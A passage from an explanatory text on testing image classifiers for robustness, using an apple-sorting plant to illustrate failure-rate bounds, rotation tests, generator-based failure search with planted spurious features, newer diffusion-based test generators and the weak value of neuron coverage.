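| Generative models | Varies widely | Lowest: the bruise may vanish | Seconds to minutes of computing, plus people to check labels | Reliance on features that nobody thought to list |

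An inspector who needs ten seconds per apple can label 3,000 fresh photographs in a little over eight hours, but a fault affecting one apple in 10,000 will probably not appear among them.

*Understanding Local Robustness of Deep Neural Networks under Natural Variations* (2020), by Zhong, Tian and Ray, gives a simple recipe for testing specified changes. They make many copies of each image, rotating each copy by a random angle of up to 30 degrees either way and shifting it by up to about 10% of its width and height. The share of copies that the classifier gets right, counting the original, is the image's "neighbour accuracy". They call an image weak if this share falls below a chosen threshold, such as 75%. In one example, a network recognises a bird but gives three different wrong labels to three rotated copies of it, while it labels another bird correctly after the same rotations.

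Researchers usually assume that rotating or shifting an image leaves its label unchanged. At an apple-sorting plant, though, a shift could push a bruise at the edge of the apple out of the picture. Rotating a photograph also rotates the shadows and the belt, which stay put when a real apple turns. The plant should therefore photograph a few apples at several angles and check that the sorter classifies these photographs much as it does the rotated copies.

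Zhong and colleagues also use rotated copies to check new images while a classifier is in service. If the copies of an image receive many different labels, the image is probably weak, and the user can treat its label with caution. With a threshold of 75%, this check reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of up to 99.1%. The plant could send apples flagged by the check to an inspector, but the check will miss any apple that the sorter gives the same wrong label at every angle.

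### Estimating a failure rate

Suppose the plant draws 3,000 apples at random, an inspector labels them, and the sorter gets every one right. If the true failure rate is *p* and the draws are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. The largest rate that would still give this result at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001.

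The plant can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. Dividing 3 by the number of draws gives nearly the same answer. One failure would raise the limit to about 0.16%, and five failures would raise it to 0.35%.

A sorter with 95% accuracy will make about 150 mistakes on 3,000 apples, and the plant would put its error rate between 4.2% and 5.8%. The zero-failure calculation suits a narrower mistake that should almost never happen, such as passing a badly crushed apple as sound. For that calculation, all 3,000 sampled apples have to be crushed. If the plant samples from all its apples and only 2% are crushed, the sample will contain about 60 crushed apples, and no failures among 60 can only put the upper limit on the failure rate for crushed apples at 4.9%.

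The bound applies only to the distribution the plant drew the apples from. If they all came from two orchards in October and were photographed under new lamps, the bound doesn't extend to other orchards, months or lamps. The draws must also be independent. Ten photographs each of 300 apples make 3,000 images, but if the sorter always treats photographs of the same apple alike, they count as only 300 draws, and the bound rises to 1%. If the plant retrains the sorter to fix the failures it found, it needs a new sample to calculate a new bound.

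The same arithmetic works for simulated variation. The tester picks a photograph at random, alters it using an angle, a position and a brightness drawn from the ranges recorded at the plant, and runs the sorter on the result. The 3,000 images need to show different apples for the bound to cover the plant's apples under that simulated variation, because 3,000 versions of one apple would give a bound for only that apple.

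Users sometimes want a bound for one input. Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, give the example of an insurer that rejects a customer and wants to show that slightly different data would have led to the same decision. They use random sampling, as in the measures of probabilistic robustness described earlier, to estimate the probability that a plausible change to the input would alter the prediction. The distribution of changes can differ between inputs.

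They argue that the distance to the nearest adversarial example is not a valid substitute for this probability. Suppose one apple's label would change if the lamps dimmed by 5 brightness steps, and another's would change if the light turned greener by 3 steps. The second apple is more fragile when measured by distance. But if the lamps' brightness varies with a standard deviation of 4 steps and their colour with a standard deviation of half a step, the classifier mislabels the first apple about 11% of the time and the second about once in a billion times.

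The bound above does not depend on the number of pixels, although Scher and Trügler say their method suits only inputs with few dimensions because it relies on random sampling. Realistic variation is harder to describe in an image with 150,000 pixels, but the plant can avoid most of that difficulty by varying a few physical quantities, such as angle and brightness, instead of separate pixels.

### Changing what a generator draws

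All these tests vary something the tester has already thought of. If the sorter has learned to judge apples by whether a leaf is attached, the tests may miss this fault because nobody thought to vary the leaf. Dunn and colleagues designed their generator-based method to find such faults.

A tester can generate new test pictures with a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers and a requested label into a picture, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish the generator's pictures from real photographs. After training, the tester keeps the generator. Requesting "palace" produces a new picture of a palace, so the picture already has a label.

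The generator works in layers, and each layer passes a large array of numbers, its activations, to the next. Earlier layers mostly determine what objects the picture contains and how they are arranged, while later ones deal with materials, edges and colours. The method adds a small array *p*ᵢ to the output of layer *g*ᵢ before passing it on:

*o*ᵢ = *g*ᵢ(*o*ᵢ₋₁) + *p*ᵢ.

The remaining layers then generate an image that fits the change. If the change moves a dog across a lawn, they fill in grass where the dog used to be. Almost every pixel around the dog changes, but the image still shows a dog on a lawn. An equally large perturbation applied directly to the pixels would not produce such a coherent image.

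To find a failure, the search starts with every *p*ᵢ at zero and follows the gradient to lower

(highest confidence in any label except the target) − (confidence in the target label) + *c*.

The tester chooses a wrong label as the target. Once the total falls below zero, the classifier prefers that label by more than the margin *c*. Dunn and colleagues altered only the first six of the generator's 18 layers, and a test took 0.8 minutes on average. In 1,000 tests, every picture ended up much farther from its starting point than the usual limits on pixel perturbations allow.

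Changes this large make the label less certain. In the team's earlier experiments, people agreed that about 80% of the altered pictures still had their original label. That is accurate enough for finding faults but not for estimating the failure rate. If a sorter fails on 1% of apples, wrong labels on 20% of the tests would far outnumber the true failures.

### Eight faults planted on purpose

It is hard to know whether a method finds real faults when nobody knows what the faults are, so Dunn and colleagues planted some. For each pair of ImageNet classes, they trained a classifier on several hundred images, which they chose and sometimes mislabelled so that an irrelevant feature predicted the label. One classifier learned to call a building a "palace" under a clear sky and a "castle" under a cloudy one. They checked on separate photographs that each classifier had learned its bias.

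They then generated 200 failing tests per classifier, half in each direction, and examined how each picture had changed. The percentages are the share of tests in which the planted feature visibly changed in the direction the bias predicts.

| Classes | Planted feature | First class to second | Second class to first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf / husky | Snow / grass | 68% | 36% |
| Palace / castle | Clear / cloudy sky | 67% | 73% |
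| Screen / monitor | Switched on / off | 48% | 32% |
| Screwdriver / ballpoint pen | Slopes down / up | 21% | 9% |
| Coffee mug / cup | Handle on right / left | 15% | 16% |
| Alp / volcano | Strong / weak colour | 94% | 88% |
| German shepherd / golden retriever | Tongue in / out | 25% | 34% |
| Orange / lemon | Leaves / no leaves | 69% | 11% |

The search used no information about the planted features. Its only goal was to change the label, and in most palace tests this made the sky cloudier. The low figures have two likely explanations. A classifier may have learned some other pattern that accompanies the planted one, or the generator may be unable to draw the change. For example, the search readily removed leaves from around oranges, but the generator seldom draws lemons surrounded by leaves.

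A detection rate of 9% means that people who already knew what to look for saw the change in nine pictures out of a hundred. A tester who did not know might well miss it. The experiment also lacks a control, and some skies would cloud over even in tests of a classifier without the bias. Dunn and colleagues compare their rates with zero for other methods, which is fair for pixel perturbations too small to see but less fair for specified changes. Mirroring a photograph moves a mug's handle to the other side and reverses a screwdriver's slope, and reducing the colour of an alp takes one line of code. Those tests would directly expose three of the eight faults, including the two that were hardest to expose with the generator. The generator is most useful for faults such as those involving snow, clouds and leaves, which no simple operation on pixels can add or remove.

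Researchers easily produced at least 200 failing tests for each pair of classes on EfficientNet-B4, then among the most accurate ImageNet classifiers. But no one could name a feature that these failures shared. A plant that classifies apples may likewise collect images of misjudged apples without knowing what they have in common.

### Whether the generator finds different faults

The generated pictures fall outside the usual limits on pixel changes, so a search within those limits could not have produced them, though it might still expose the same weaknesses. To check, Dunn and colleagues took failing tests made for EfficientNet-B4 and ran them on two ResNet-50 networks that had undergone adversarial training. They reasoned that if generated pictures and pixel perturbations exposed the same weaknesses, adversarial training should help with both.

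| Tests made for | Robust networks' accuracy on pixel perturbations | Robust networks' accuracy on generated tests |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B4 | 56% and 53% | 27% and 24% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 36% and 32% | 25% and 22% |

The robust networks correctly classified about twice as many of the pixel-perturbed images from EfficientNet-B4 as of the generated ones. But the comparison has no baseline, because the paper does not report how many of the generated pictures the robust networks got right before the search altered them. Suppose they got 60% right, a little less than a robust ResNet-50 scored on ordinary photographs in the comparison described earlier. Then the pixel perturbations lowered their accuracy by about 5 points and the generated changes by about 35. If a fifth of the generated tests no longer deserve their original label, that alone would lower the score from 60% to about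 48%, roughly a third of the drop.

The rest of the drop probably reflects real mistakes, but these need not have a separate cause. The generated changes are far larger, and a larger change is more likely to make any network fail. The gap is also much smaller for the tests made for an ordinary ResNet-50. The experiment is therefore good evidence that adversarial training does not fix the failures the generator finds, but weaker evidence that the two methods expose different faults. A cleaner experiment would keep only pictures that the robust networks classified correctly before the change and whose labels people confirmed afterward.

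*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers, offers some independent support for a difference. It describes a comparison of gradient attacks with another kind of test generator, in which retraining a network on the failures from one did not fix the failures from the other. A plant that buys an adversarially trained sorter should not assume that the sorter will ignore leaves.

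### Unrealistic pictures that people can still recognise

Generated pictures often look slightly wrong, and a plant manager may object that no such apple exists. Dunn and colleagues reply that their purpose does not require realism. If a classifier correctly labels an unrealistic picture of a palace but calls it a castle once clouds appear, something is wrong with how it tells the two apart. They add that anyone who wants classifiers to see as people do should care about pictures that people can recognise, realistic or not.

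The reply works for diagnosis. It also seems to justify pixel perturbations, since they leave a picture perfectly recognisable, but a tester can't follow them up with real photographs, because no one can go out and photograph a particular pattern of speckle. Clouds do occur in real photographs, so a tester can collect pictures of palaces under cloudy skies and see whether the classifier fails on them. Similarly, if an artificial-looking apple changes label when it gains a leaf, a tester at the plant can easily photograph real apples with real leaves to find out whether the failure matters there.

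### Newer generators

Methods from 2026 try to make the pictures more realistic or the causes easier to name. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) presents HyNeA, which leaves a diffusion model unchanged and attaches a second network that adjusts the model's internal values as it removes noise. For each test, HyNeA trains the second network until the classifier gives the finished picture a chosen wrong label, with a penalty for moving far from the original picture.

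HyNeA always produced the chosen label on ten ImageNet classes and three classifiers, and took about 64 to 98 seconds per test on average. Twenty people then judged samples from HyNeA and two other generators.

| Generator | Original label kept | Realism, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| HyNeA | 79% | 0.75 |
| GIFTbench | 46% | 0.44 |
| Mimicry | 29% | 0.39 |

The advantage over Mimicry, measured on 20 pictures from each method, is convincing. The figures for GIFTbench come from only four pictures, and the judges agreed only moderately. In about a fifth of HyNeA's "failures", the classifier may still have been right to change its answer.

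Weissl and colleagues criticise gradient-based pixel perturbations because they "rarely correspond to realistic failures". But their own method, HyNeA, also follows the classifier's gradient, and earlier work found that steering diffusion models this way can hide an ordinary adversarial perturbation in a convincing picture. HyNeA's pictures change visibly, but the visible change may not be what fooled the classifier. A tester could check by blurring the picture slightly or running a second classifier on it.

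*Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) describes Detect, a method that changes one feature of an image at a time. Its image generator has 9,088 internal settings, many of which control a single visible attribute, such as eyebrow height or lighting. Detect finds the settings to which the classifier is most sensitive and changes each separately. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, then classifies each change as relevant or irrelevant to the label. If an irrelevant change lowers the classifier's raw score by more than 40%, Detect reports that the classifier relies on that feature.

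Two classifiers that detect eyeglasses on faces were 99.7% and 99.2% accurate, so an ordinary test set hardly separates them. Among the changes that influenced each classifier on multiple faces, 86 of 415 (21%) for the first and 113 of 168 (67%) for the second were irrelevant to whether the face had eyeglasses. The first reacted to eyebrows, clothing and the style of the frames, and the second to lighting and the width of the face. Most of these changes lowered the classifier's confidence but did not necessarily make it choose the wrong label. The plant could use such changes as a list of conditions to test with real apples.

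A test of this kind took little more than a second, compared with about 97 seconds for Mimicry. Chen and colleagues also retrained the first classifier's final layer on a mixture of ordinary and generated pictures. Accuracy rose from 93.5% to 100% on generated pictures they had set aside, and stayed at 99.7% on ordinary ones. Because the same generator made the pictures used for retraining and the ones set aside, the improvement doesn't show that the classifier would make fewer mistakes on new photographs.

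A third approach keeps the generated pictures close to the bulk of the data. Merabishvili and colleagues found that people accept more pictures when the generator stays near its average, which also saves work. Without this restriction, 504 starting pictures of handwritten digits produced 11 failing tests that people accepted. When they tightened the restriction for each picture only as far as necessary, 161 starting pictures produced 15. On CIFAR-10, this adaptive restriction brought no real benefit, but a fixed, strong one produced 16 accepted tests from 118 starting pictures, instead of 13 from 275.

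The strong restriction made the accepted CIFAR-10 pictures about 20% less varied, as measured by perceptual distance. The plant's fresh photographs already cover typical apples well, so it would use a generator for the unusual ones, which are the ones the restriction removes.

### Counting active neurons

A tester with thousands of possible images also needs some way to decide when the tests are sufficient. In ordinary software, testers measure how much of the code their tests run, since a line that no test runs may contain an undiscovered error. Neuron coverage applies the idea to networks. A neuron is one of the network's small computing units, and

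neuron coverage = neurons whose output exceeds a threshold on at least one test ÷ all neurons.

The outputs in each layer are first rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If four of six neurons exceed the threshold, coverage is 67%.

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested whether raising neuron coverage improves a set of tests. They modified two standard attacks, including projected gradient descent, by adding a term that favors perturbations that activate more neurons. They produced 2,095 sets of 100 images each, using eight networks and many settings, and measured how coverage correlated with the sets' other qualities.

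Higher coverage generally went with worse tests. Of 64 correlations between coverage and the share of successful attacks, only 2 were strong and positive, while 33 were negative. Of 64 correlations between coverage and how natural the images looked, by two automatic measures, 1 supported coverage and 44 were negative. Wrong answers also tended to fall on fewer labels as coverage rose. As the researchers gave coverage more weight, average attack success fell from 65% to 35%.

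Part of that fall is unsurprising, because a search with two goals does worse at each. Since the "defects" were successful attacks, the experiment can't show how coverage relates to mistakes on ordinary photographs. Harel-Canada and colleagues say their result concerns correlation and coverage may have other uses. However, Guo and colleagues report other studies that found no significant link between neuron coverage and errors on natural images, and only weak links with robustness and fairness.

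Coverage also depends on the threshold. With 100 unaltered images, average coverage across the eight networks was 86% at a threshold of 0 and 1.2% at a threshold of 0.75, so the plant could report almost any figure by changing the threshold.

If the plant can label only some of its photographs, the sorter's uncertainty is a better guide than coverage to which ones to label. In one study that Guo and colleagues describe, measures of uncertainty identified misclassified images better than coverage did, and retraining on the images they selected improved accuracy more. The plant must keep these photographs out of its random sample, because including them would make the estimated error rate too high.

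### Where a pixel-perturbation test still earns a place

The plant should spend its first day of labelling on the random sample, because nothing else gives an error rate. It can then run the corruptions and rotations overnight, and use a generator only if some mistakes remain unexplained. Adding a search for pixel perturbations takes little extra work and can help the plant in three ways.

Running the same adversarial search on the same photographs can reveal a change in training between versions of the apple sorter. If a retrained sorter fails at a much smaller perturbation budget than its predecessor did, mislabelled apples and overfitting are worth checking first, even if accuracy on the random sample looks normal.

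If retrained apple sorters fail on the same perturbed images, they may have learned a shared pattern, such as the grain of the skin, that testers can check on real apples.

Finally, a mathematical proof that no perturbation within a budget changes the label also covers changes that small when no attacker caused them. Suppose the plant replaces its image software, and the new version never alters a pixel value by more than one step. If the sorter has a proof for a budget of 1/255 on a photograph, the new software cannot change that photograph's label. A search for adversarial perturbations can't replace the proof, but if it finds a failure, the plant can test the new software directly by running its old photographs through it and counting the labels that change.
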